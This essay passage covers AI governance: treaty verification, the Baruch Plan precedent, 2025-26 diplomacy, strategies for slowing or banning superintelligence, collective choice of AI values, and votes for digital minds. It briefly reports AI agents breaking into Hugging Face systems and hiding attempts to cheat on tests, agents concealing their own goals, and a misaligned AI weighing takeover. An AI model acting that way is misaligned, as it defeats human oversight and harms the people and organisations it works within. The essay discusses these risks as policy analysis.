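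### Deposits, stages and inspections

One remedy, which Justen tentatively suggests, is for both sides to deposit money with a neutral party and lose it if they cheat. If each deposited $500 billion and inspectors caught 80% of cheating, a side that cheated would expect to lose $400 billion. That might deter a government from hiding an ordinary research programme, but it wouldn't deter one that expected to dominate the world economy by cheating. Russia continued its invasion of Ukraine after Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank reserves in 2022.

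Placing data centres abroad would guarantee a leading state's promises better than money would, because the host countries could switch them off if it broke the agreement. This is part of the appeal of jointly owned AI projects. But the threat works only while the leading state needs those data centres, and it could copy the model home and build more data centres there.

Rivals could also exchange concessions in small, reversible steps. For example, China might halt a programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart the work if the United States broke the agreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 workshop, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues recommend starting with low-stakes cooperation to build habits and institutions for later.

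Step-by-step cooperation works less well as AGI approaches. Suppose cheating brings a one-off gain worth 3, but a rival who discovers it ends cooperation worth 1 a year. With ten years left before AGI, the cheater loses 7 overall. With two years left, it gains 1. *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 study by RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the government, finds the same weakness in a more detailed model. Punishment stops being an effective deterrent once states think AGI is near. Fear of causing a catastrophe that would harm them too gives states some reason not to cheat, but it doesn't deter every state that wants to be first. RAND therefore recommends an early agreement on rules that tie a country's position after AGI to how it behaved before. However, a country that cheats could still end up strong enough to ignore those rules.

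#### Counting chips

Chips are easier for inspectors to track than ideas, because a large training run needs a big building full of specialised processors and a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can make the best processors. An agreement could require countries to register their chips and let inspectors check how the largest clusters are used.

RAND's study points out that governments should start with domestic oversight, because a government that doesn't know what its own AI companies are doing can't prove to a rival that they are complying. Licences, audits and registers of computing power are therefore both ordinary regulation and a first step towards a treaty. Whether a deal is feasible depends on the side that finds openness more burdensome, so it could make sense for one rival to help the other pay for inspections. RAND also wants research on hardware that could confirm how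 a chip was used without revealing trade secrets.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI can be nearly identical, and inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would expose a country's military and economic secrets. They instead favour a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance through special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing access to markets. Making military systems recognisable could help prevent an accidental war, but it wouldn't slow a race to superintelligence, which might come from a civilian laboratory.

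Better methods also weaken any limit based on chips. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous model halves every year, a project that needs 100,000 today will need 12,500 in three years. Inspectors would have to lower the limit repeatedly, and each time it would apply to more harmless users.

Inspections can fail even if they detect every violation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that reporting is not enough if a state could gain a decisive advantage, or cause a catastrophe, before others could respond. Chips that block forbidden work would be safer than chips that only report it, but nobody has yet shown that the blocking chips could withstand years of tampering by a determined government with its own laboratories.

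### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed an agreement of this kind in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards, and license and inspect the rest. It would also develop atomic energy for peaceful use. The plan drew on an earlier American report, which proposed spreading the authority's plants among several countries so that no government could get far ahead of the others by seizing the plants on its own soil.

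The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only in stages, once the controls were working. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

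The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. It would have had to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after disposing of those bombs, the Americans would have known how to make more. Most UN members were friendly to Washington, so an authority without a veto looked like one the United States would control. Inspectors would also have discovered how weak the war had left the Soviet Union. Stalin was already building a bomb, with help from spies such as Fuchs, and had good reason to expect success.

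The Americans were suspicious too. President Truman told Baruch that the country shouldn't throw away its gun until it was sure that others couldn't arm themselves. In July, while the talks continued, the US Navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition blocked it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Historians still disagree about whether better terms would have changed Stalin's mind.

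The leading state wanted the other to stop first, and the other suspected that the leader would never give up its advantage. China would probably respond with the same suspicion to a proposal that it halt its AI research while American companies keep their best models.

An AI agreement would be harder to inspect than a nuclear one because uranium mines have few innocent uses, while hospitals, banks and armies all use AI chips. Companies also own the leading AI systems, so each government would have to control its own industry before it could promise anything. But the lead in AI is much shorter than the four-year lead the Americans had in nuclear weapons, which helps because neither side would be bargaining with a monopolist.

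The most important difference between nuclear bombs and advanced AI is that a misaligned superintelligence could try to escape, and the government that built it may be its first victim. American officials in 1946 had little to fear from their own bombs if they stored them properly. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to suggest that shared dangers, such as misalignment or the spread of AI to terrorists, could create conditions for cooperation. This works only if both governments believe in the danger before either thinks it has won the race.

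### Diplomacy in 2025 and 2026

None of the main international initiatives on AI yet obliges a country to limit its AI or share the gains from it:

| Initiative or position | Safety | Sharing | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Yes | It can study benefits but has none to give | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes | Yes, mainly help with skills and infrastructure | No |
| Declaration by 22 countries | Yes | Not a main demand | No |
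| Manchester Compact | Yes | Only a general aim of public benefit | Not agreed yet |
| President Trump's position | Mostly left to national governments | No international scheme | No |
| China's proposed cooperation body | Yes | Yes | Not in the 2025 proposal |

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025. It has 40 independent experts from all regions, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Their first brief, in September, examined how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some hid their attempts to cheat on the tests. The panel concluded that AI safety may be becoming a matter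 of collective security. The panel can't give orders, but a shared account of an accident is useful to governments that don't trust each other's intelligence services.

The panel's reports will contribute to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to El Balad's *لجنة أممية تحذر من تراجع فاعلية ضوابط الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Every UN member can take part in the Dialogue, so countries without leading AI companies can use it to raise both safety and the sharing of AI's benefits, though it wasn't designed for negotiating a treaty.

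On the day the panel published its brief, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control. They asked governments to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A day later, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of two leading American companies, asked for more international cooperation than Trump would accept. They asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute.

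Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that humans must always keep control of AI. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the four guardrails proposed by the prime minister, Andy Burnham: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Public benefit means using AI for things like science and medicine, and Burnham hasn't proposed a fund or a right of access. G20 leaders normally make political promises rather than treaties. The summit is also a year away, and several generations of models could be released before then.

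Any agreement will need the United States. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He has since softened a little. Reuters reported in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", though he conceded that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, according to Bloomberg. That leaves room for talks on specific dangers, such as AI-designed pathogens, but hardly any for a treaty with inspectors.

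President Xi Jinping again promoted China's proposed world AI cooperation organisation at a Pacific summit in autumn 2025. China presented it as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries share in AI. The proposal covers more of what poorer countries want than the British plan does. The organisation would also give China influence over technical standards and new customers for its companies, much as American export packages do for the United States.

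In November 2024, the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) describes this agreement as modest but a possible foundation for further restraint. Neither side had to give up anything it wanted, which is probably why they could agree.

### Three strategies

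#### Keep the advantage and the options

RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026) advises the United States not to commit to a strategy yet. It compares seven strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and finds that each relies on unsettled assumptions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, lists the five main uncertainties: how soon AI becomes too dangerous, whether people can coexist with it, whether states can restrain themselves, whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage, and whether governments can suppress a rival's programme.

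Meanwhile the government would pay for safety research, tools to verify future agreements, emergency plans and ways to share the benefits. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks current American policy is closer to pure acceleration, like spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a related RAND proposal, suggests making the country more resilient without slowing its own progress, so that it has less to fear from a rival's breakthrough.

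This is sensible advice for a government that doesn't know what is coming, and verification tools would be useful under any strategy. But an American lead that keeps every option open also leaves room for domination, and China can't easily tell which option Washington will choose. Waiting also has a drawback, because by RAND's own analysis, rivals can enforce an agreement more easily while AGI still seems distant.

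Countries without frontier AI would remain customers, allies or recipients of aid. The strategy's stated purpose is to secure American advantage and humanity's survival with agency, and Washington would decide how much to share. Those countries would have some bargaining power, since the great powers still need their resources and markets. Even so, Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* reports that RAND's Matan Chorev expects the gap between the great powers and emerging ones to grow. The June order against foreign users of Anthropic's best models shows how quickly Washington can act.

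#### Slow down together

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal between the United States and China in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and everyone advances slowly together. If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the other's computing power. The AI Futures Project recommends this plan but doesn't expect governments to follow it.

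The plan addresses the commitment problem directly, because no one gets far enough ahead to stop needing the others. Conditions would be safe while the deal lasted, but if it collapsed they would be very dangerous unless the threat to the data centres kept everyone from racing. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two dozen well-informed teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 92% chance of disaster if they race.

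Experts also disagree about whether slow development is safe. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states can't tell how close their rivals are, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Plan A would address Kreps's concern by publishing the research, which would remove much of the uncertainty without a faster race, though it might not reveal a secret military project.

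Companies might reach an agreement even if governments won't. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) discusses a fallback in which leading companies that take alignment seriously pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts, and spend that time on safety research with very advanced AI. A two-month lead would allow a two-month pause. This is better than nothing, but a handful of executives would decide when everyone else faced the risk.

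Under Plan A, engineers in Nairobi could read the same research as those in California, and an African or Indian company might reach the frontier, though it would still need chips. Sick people everywhere would wait longer for any cures superintelligence could provide, and they would need a say in how long.

#### Prohibit superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research until developers can proceed safely. People could keep using today's AI. The paper's main argument is that humanity could probably survive most other AI disasters, but not systems that could permanently take power from it. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent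 AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act without waiting for another warning.

An article in Persuasion replying to an essay by Miotti argues that intelligence isn't a single measurable quantity, that self-improvement always levels off, and that machines won't develop goals of their own. It adds that a ban could deprive us of vaccines and protection against other catastrophes. This last objection is serious, since a halt would delay benefits as well as dangers. The others are weaker. Self-improvement could level off far above human ability, and a treaty could limit training runs without defining intelligence. The UN panel has also warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

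Enforcement is the harder problem. A country that secretly broke the ban would have fewer competitors than in an open race, so the reward for cheating would grow as others complied more fully. The coalition would also need to keep lowering its limits as methods improved and decide how to respond to a country that refused inspectors.

For countries without frontier AI, a ban would remove a danger they didn't create and can't control. They would give up little that they have now, but perhaps large future benefits. A ban would also preserve today's ranking, since American and Chinese companies would keep the best permitted models and most of the chips. Poorer countries could ask for guaranteed access to those models in return for signing. They have a little bargaining power, because a ban needs inspectors everywhere that someone could hide a data centre.

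## Who decides what the common good is, and whose good counts?

A treaty could oblige every AI developer to work for the public benefit without settling what that is. Bostrom's common good principle doesn't settle it either. It refers to widely shared ethical ideals, but people who share an ideal often disagree about how to apply it. Nearly everyone wants to protect children, for example. But if a 14-year-old asks an AI tutor about contraception and her parents have forbidden the subject, the tutor has to either answer or refuse, and people would disagree about which protects her.

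"Widely shared" might mean that most people in the world support an ideal. A stricter test requires support from most people in every large culture or religion. The rules that pass this test are mostly prohibitions, such as those against murder and slavery, and they leave much undecided. "Widely shared" could also mean what people would support if they knew more and thought more clearly. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI could work this out, and Bostrom later took up the idea in *Superintelligence*. But nobody can observe what people would support under those conditions, so everyone would have to trust the AI's answer.

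Pope Leo XIV thinks we already know the principles that should guide AI. He told researchers at the Vatican on 30 October that we lack international institutions to put them into practice, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race*. Such institutions would still need a way to decide when people disagree about how a principle applies. They could hold a vote now, let developers write the values under public scrutiny, or postpone the biggest choices until people understand more.

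### Voting on values

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, wants democratic processes to choose the values of superintelligent AI. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined up to five companies, each running a million copies of its smartest one to three AIs. About ten minds would then decide almost everything, so their values would matter enormously.

A vote would give people a say in the values they have to live under. But people who lose an election usually accept the result partly because they may win the next one. In a vote on the permanent values of a superintelligence, the losers would have no later chance to win, so 51% of people could bind the other 49% forever.

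The result could also depend on who runs the vote, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three aims for AI:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Freedom | Equality | Tradition |
| B | Equality | Tradition | Freedom |
| C | Tradition | Freedom | Equality |

Two of the three groups prefer freedom to equality, two prefer equality to tradition, and two prefer tradition to freedom. If the chair holds a vote between two of these aims and then a vote between the winner and the third aim, the third aim always wins. The chair can therefore pick the winner by choosing the order of the votes.

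Opinion surveys suggest that many people would not trust the leading AI powers with these decisions. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a Pew Research Center survey of more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, asked whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government and 53% trusted the European Union, but only 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Nearly all the leading developers are in the United States and China. The survey led to no known change in policy, and it provides little evidence of what values people want an AI to have.

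Randomly selected citizens' assemblies can look at a question in more depth. In 2017, 64% of voting members of an Irish assembly of 99 citizens backed legal abortion without restriction as to reasons. Parliament then called a referendum, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly had influence because parliament had promised to respond and voters made the final decision. An assembly on AI values would need similar backing from a government with authority over the developers, which for most of the world would be a foreign government.

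### Letting developers write the values

In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, William MacAskill said that a few people at a few AI companies currently decide how AI systems respond when millions of users ask about politics, therapy or ethical dilemmas. He describes a range of possible AIs, from one that does whatever its user wants, like a hammer, to one that has its own goals and helps only if it is paid or feels like it. He would like an AI in between, one that encourages people to reflect and consider others but doesn't promote a particular moral view.

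This sounds modest, but somebody still has to decide which nudges are uncontroversial. Telling the 14-year-old to talk to her parents would be good advice in one family and dangerous in another. In *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, an extract from his May encyclical on AI, Leo XIV warns that an AI system's seemingly objective answers reflect the cultural assumptions of the people who designed and trained it.

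Some developers have consulted the public. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to rank possible answers to contentious requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes and decided against others. The exercise therefore changed some of the company's decisions, but the company wrote the questions, recruited the participants and made the final decisions.

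In 2023, Anthropic asked a more open question by letting about 1,000 Americans propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Only about half of the resulting ideas overlapped with the principles the company had written itself. People may therefore seem to agree with a developer more when they judge its answers than when they propose their own.

Public scrutiny works best when mistakes can be corrected. If a chatbot lectures people about religion, users complain and the company can fix the next version. But today's choices may also influence the values of a superintelligence, and MacAskill compares writing those values to "writing instructions to god". Complaints would be useless once nobody could correct the system.

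### Keeping the large choices open

Lock-in is a state in which values, rulers or institutions become nearly impossible to change. In the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom argues that permanent, worldwide lock-in may become feasible for the first time because AI could censor dissent automatically and detect disloyal thoughts. Lock-in may also be hard to notice, and he compares it to a supertanker that keeps moving for a long time after somebody has destroyed its engine.

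Some changes would remove people's wish to undo them. If a political movement persuaded its members to take a drug that made doubt unbearable, they would then sincerely vote to keep taking it. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially choices of this kind.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then enter a "long reflection" to work out what kind of future is best, and only afterwards try to achieve it. During this reflection, people could still do minor things, and things they were confident were good, but would avoid steps that might be irreversible mistakes. Proposed lengths range from centuries to perhaps a million years, according to *Long reflection*, an entry in the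 Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia.

MacAskill's version is broader. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (Forethought, January 2026), he argues against choosing an ideal society and aiming straight for it. Utopias have a bad record. Plato's, for instance, had rulers who censored poetry and secretly arranged who had children with whom. MacAskill would instead aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards something good. Such a society would plausibly have a very low risk of permanent catastrophe, allow people with different moral views to flourish, and make major decisions thoughtfully. A long reflection is one form this could take. He also rejects the more cautious approach of fixing obvious problems one at a time, because it could miss a threat to everyone's survival.

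A simple calculation supports waiting. Suppose the best future is worth 100 and any other is worth 10. If we choose now and have a 40% chance of picking the best, the choice is worth 46 on average. If more thought raised that chance to 80%, the choice would be worth 82. Waiting is then better unless the chance of losing everything in the meantime is above 44%. At a risk of 0.1% a year, waiting would be better than choosing now for up to about 580 years. A wait of a million years would make sense only if the yearly risk were below about one in 1.7 million.

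#### Whom does waiting favour?

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker asks whether humanity could reach a period of long reflection, sustain it, or use it to discover the best future. Reaching it may require some of the choices that people want to postpone. For example, if only a world government with mass surveillance could prevent disaster, people would have to decide how much freedom is worth before the reflection began.

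Delay also helps some people and hurts others. Whoever has the most money, chips and votes at the start keeps that advantage during the delay, and people who are sick may die waiting for a cure. A government that is sure of its religion or ideology has little reason to wait, and *Viatopia and Buy-In* identifies the difficulty of persuading everyone as perhaps the main challenge.

MacAskill compares his approach to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, which set up a way of making decisions instead of settling the results in advance. But that process favoured slaveholders. The Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and even an amendment couldn't change this. It also counted three-fifths of enslaved people toward each state's seats in the House of Representatives, so slave states gained power from people who couldn't vote.

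He wants power to be widely distributed during the waiting period. He told Wiblin that any single ruler probably has mistaken values, and that people with total power rarely hear from equals who disagree with them. But distributing power makes the wait harder to enforce. If each of twenty independent powers had a 1% chance of breaking the agreement in any year, there would be an 18% chance every year that at least one did.

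Bostrom and Shulman also point out that if digital societies run much faster than ours but have wars and revolutions as often as ours in their own time, a human would live through far too many. If a digital society ran 100 times as fast and had one upheaval every 50 of its own years, a human would live through 160 in an 80-year life. They therefore want extremely stable peace and legal protections, perhaps with AI systems that permanently enforce treaties, but such systems could also permanently enforce a tyrant's rules.

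Postponement is still the best of the three answers for choices that nobody could reverse. It can't replace voting or public scrutiny, because some choices can't wait, such as how the tutor answers the 14-year-old tonight. One compromise is to make important rules expire. If a law on AI values lapsed every ten years unless a new majority renewed it, its supporters would have to keep persuading people, and its opponents would get another chance to defeat it. This would work only if whoever controlled the strongest AI obeyed the expiry date.

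### Can people still consent?

All three approaches assume that people's agreement is meaningful. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost any person or group into almost any position or deal, unless they had similarly powerful AI to help them. A signature or a vote would then depend mostly on who owned the best persuader. They think people would need extra protection, as children and adults with cognitive impairments do now.

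Nothing that powerful is known to exist. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss politics with 19 models. The models changed some people's minds, but far from everyone's. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a company or political party that wanted to win arguments would have a reason to tolerate more false claims from its models.

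Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person's consent might count only if she had a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" approved the deal on her behalf. Suppose a company offers a million farmers $500 each for a lifelong dividend worth $50,000, and persuades 95% of those who have no help. If advisers stop nine in ten of these bad sales, the number of farmers who lose their dividend falls from 950,000 to 95,000. But if every adviser is a copy of one model, the company may need to find only one argument that fools it. The same average failure rate could then mean that nine attempts in ten fail completely and the other succeeds with nearly all the farmers at once.

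The farmer's adviser must also be independent of the company. A free adviser from the company that wants her dividend would be worse than none, because she would trust it. She can't inspect an adviser's code herself, but Bostrom and Shulman suggest that each person could rely on an authority she already trusts, such as a union or a church, to check one system. If the systems checked by rival authorities all agree, people on different sides have good reason to believe them.

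A guardian protects people who ignore advice, but it also takes decisions away from them. That may be reasonable for a contract that would cost a family its income for life, but it would be dangerous in elections, since whoever controlled the guardians could cancel votes. Voters would do better with advisers they could ignore. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest keeping the most persuasive systems off the market until defences exist.

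Superintelligence might make voting seem unnecessary. Bostrom and colleagues note that elections bring scattered knowledge into government and make it take account of many people's interests. A superintelligence might have more information than all the voters together and predict what they want without asking. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether taking part in politics would still be valuable for its own sake. Elections also have a practical use, because they let voters remove a government that serves them badly. Voters would not have that power over a machine just because it could predict their wishes perfectly, so they could not remove it if it stopped acting on them.

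### Do digital minds count?

An AI with feelings or interests of its own might have a claim to be included in the common good. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. An exact working copy of a woman's brain on a computer would then matter as much as she does. Equal status wouldn't always mean equal treatment, because digital minds may have quite different needs. Bostrom and Shulman offer these ideas tentatively, and say it isn't obvious whether present AI systems are conscious to any degree.

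*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that the list of propositions is too conservative and too human. It objects that the list adapts the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to beings that may not fit the Declaration's basic concepts. For example, if a thousand copies of a digital mind share all their memories, it is unclear whether they are one individual or a thousand, and how any right belonging to "everyone" applies to them depends on the answer.

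#### The Pope's objection

In his October speech, Leo rejected rights or legal personhood for AI. "Machines are tools, not persons," he said, according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'*. He argued that machines have no body, feel neither joy nor pain and don't know from within what love or responsibility means. He also warned that giving them rights could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, from the sympathetic newsletter Letters from Leo, takes this warning to be about liability, because if a chatbot with legal personhood harmed a child, its maker could blame the chatbot.

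The argument about responsibility is strong whatever one thinks about machine consciousness. A company is a legal person, and its shareholders normally don't have to pay its debts. An AI with legal personhood and no money could protect its maker from liability in much the same way. But lawmakers could forbid cruelty to digital minds without making them legally responsible for anything. The law already forbids cruelty to dogs, and when a dog bites someone, its owner may have to pay.

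His claim that AI feels nothing is harder to assess. The encyclical says that developers only partly understand how their systems work, and that any statement about AI may soon be out of date. This is a reason to doubt confident claims that AI does or doesn't feel, particularly about future systems that copy the workings of a brain.

If we treat minds that can suffer as tools, we might mistreat billions of them, but if we give votes to machines that feel nothing, we hand power to whoever makes them. So it makes sense to introduce cheap protections long before votes. Bostrom and Shulman suggest storing advanced AI systems when they stop running, so that people could revive them later and make amends. They think it might be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the budget on this, which would be $10 million for a company that spends $10 billion on running its models.

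MacAskill has a more self-interested reason to give AI systems some property of their own. An AI with something to lose may prefer a deal to a rebellion. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of taking over an economy worth $1 quadrillion. If it valued every dollar equally, people would have to offer it $500 trillion to give up. But if it already had $1 million, would keep that even after a failed attempt, and valued every doubling of its wealth equally, about $32 billion would be enough. He wants developers to train AI systems to be risk-averse in this way. The AI would also have to believe the offer, which is difficult when it has no court to turn to and can't tell a real offer from a test.

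#### Minds that want nearly everything

Some digital minds might have stronger claims to resources than any human. Bostrom and Shulman use the term "super-beneficiary" for a mind that gets far more well-being than a person does from the same resources. A strict utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, might give such minds everything and leave humans nothing. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticises Bostrom and Shulman's earlier paper for confusing the claim of one mind that might benefit enormously from a resource with the combined claims of a huge number of ordinary minds that might each benefit a little. Limits on copying would reduce only the second kind of claim.

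Bostrom and Shulman consider a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. The utilitarian would get 99.99% of what she wanted. In an economy ten million times the size of today's, each of 8.3 billion people would still have about $15 million a year. But if the economy grew only a hundredfold, each would have about $152, so agreeing to the split before the growth arrived would be reckless. They also say there is a weaker case for letting existing humanity control a much larger share, such as 10%.

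### The voting trilemma

If digital minds count equally, it seems unfair to deny them votes. But a digital mind can copy itself, and its copies may all vote the same way. Bostrom and colleagues say a democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, limit the creation of new persons, or let people buy political power by making copies.

Suppose a country has ten million human voters, of whom six million oppose a new law and four million support it. The supporters need just over two million more votes. If digital citizens could vote and each cost $1,000 a year to run, supporters could run two million of them for election day alone for about $5.5 million. If the law required citizens to have existed for a year before voting, the cost would be $2 billion, which the richest companies could still afford. Opponents could create digital citizens too. If each side created 50 million, both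 would have spent a great deal of money, and human voters would have only 9% of the votes.

Denying votes to digital minds prevents this. But if the same country needed 100 million of them as workers, ten million humans would rule a population ten times as large as their own. Anyone who accepts that the workers have equal moral status should find that very hard to defend.

Limiting copies is fairer to the minds that already exist. One million digital citizens who doubled in number every month would outnumber the ten million humans within four months. If the law let their numbers grow by only 1% a year, this would take more than 230 years. But the government would have to check what happens inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using digital inspectors that report any crime and forget everything else they saw. A country with strict limits might also fall behind one that let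 its digital workforce grow freely.

#### Dividing one vote among copies

Bostrom and colleagues also describe a system of inherited votes, which would prevent anyone from buying an election by copying minds. Today's voters would each start with one vote, as would their existing children when they grow up. Anyone who created a new person would share her vote with that person, so a family or a group of copies would never gain votes by growing. If a mind made 999 copies of itself, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote.

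The rule would apply to human children as well, which has odd results. Suppose children inherit all their parents' votes when the parents die, and people always marry into families of the same size as their own:

| Children per couple | Votes per grandparent | Votes per parent | Votes per grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Two | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three | 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

After two generations, someone from a line of only children would have nine times as many votes as someone from a line of larger families. Applying the rule only to digital minds would avoid this, but would treat equal persons differently because of how they came into existence. Bostrom and Shulman would allow such an exception in some cases, such as limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies.

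Copies can also grow apart. After twenty years, one might be a nurse and another a soldier who disagrees with her on most issues, yet they would still share a single vote. A mind that a company built from scratch might have no voting ancestor and so no vote. And because each family's share of the vote would never change, the system would lock in the balance of today's electorate.

The economist Robin Hanson proposes instead giving faster minds more votes. A computer's owner would get the same number of votes for running one mind at full speed as for running a thousand at a thousandth of that speed. This would remove the advantage of making many slow, cheap copies, but someone who bought a second computer would still get twice as many votes.

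Divided votes solve the problem of bought elections but don't protect the copies. A million exploited workers sharing one vote could not elect anybody. They would need rights that don't depend on winning elections, such as a ban on cruelty and a right to refuse work. Bostrom and colleagues mention requiring anyone who creates a mind to set aside enough money for it to live well, which would protect the new mind and make copying more expensive. A combination of guaranteed rights, limits on copying and divided votes seems the least bad answer, although it gives up strict political equality.

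MacAskill acknowledges how little anyone has worked out. When 80,000 Hours asked him about a society of humans and trillions of AI beings, he said, "I have no clue what that good society looks like."

### A cosmic host

Bostrom would extend the question beyond Earth, to what he calls the "cosmic host": powers elsewhere whose norms we might have reason to respect. He thinks such a host probably exists. Its members might be distant civilisations in an enormous universe, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. He compares us to a guest who follows the house rules even if they seem odd. On this view, building a superintelligence to serve only humans could be a kind of selfishness.

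He also warns against insisting on the voting rule that seems fairest to us. The host might count persons, countries or civilisations equally, or give more weight to the powerful or to those who came first. Since we don't know which rule it uses, he suggests humility and perhaps leaving most decisions to a wiser stage of human civilisation. But he adds that our descendants, though they might know more about the host's norms, might care less about following them.

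Nobody has heard from the host, so anyone could claim that it favours their own plan, and nobody could check. Bostrom thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence and may dislike delays that make us less likely ever to do so, which could count against a long reflection. The safest part of his advice is to build AI that cooperates with others and doesn't try to take everything, which people have good reason to want even if no host exists.
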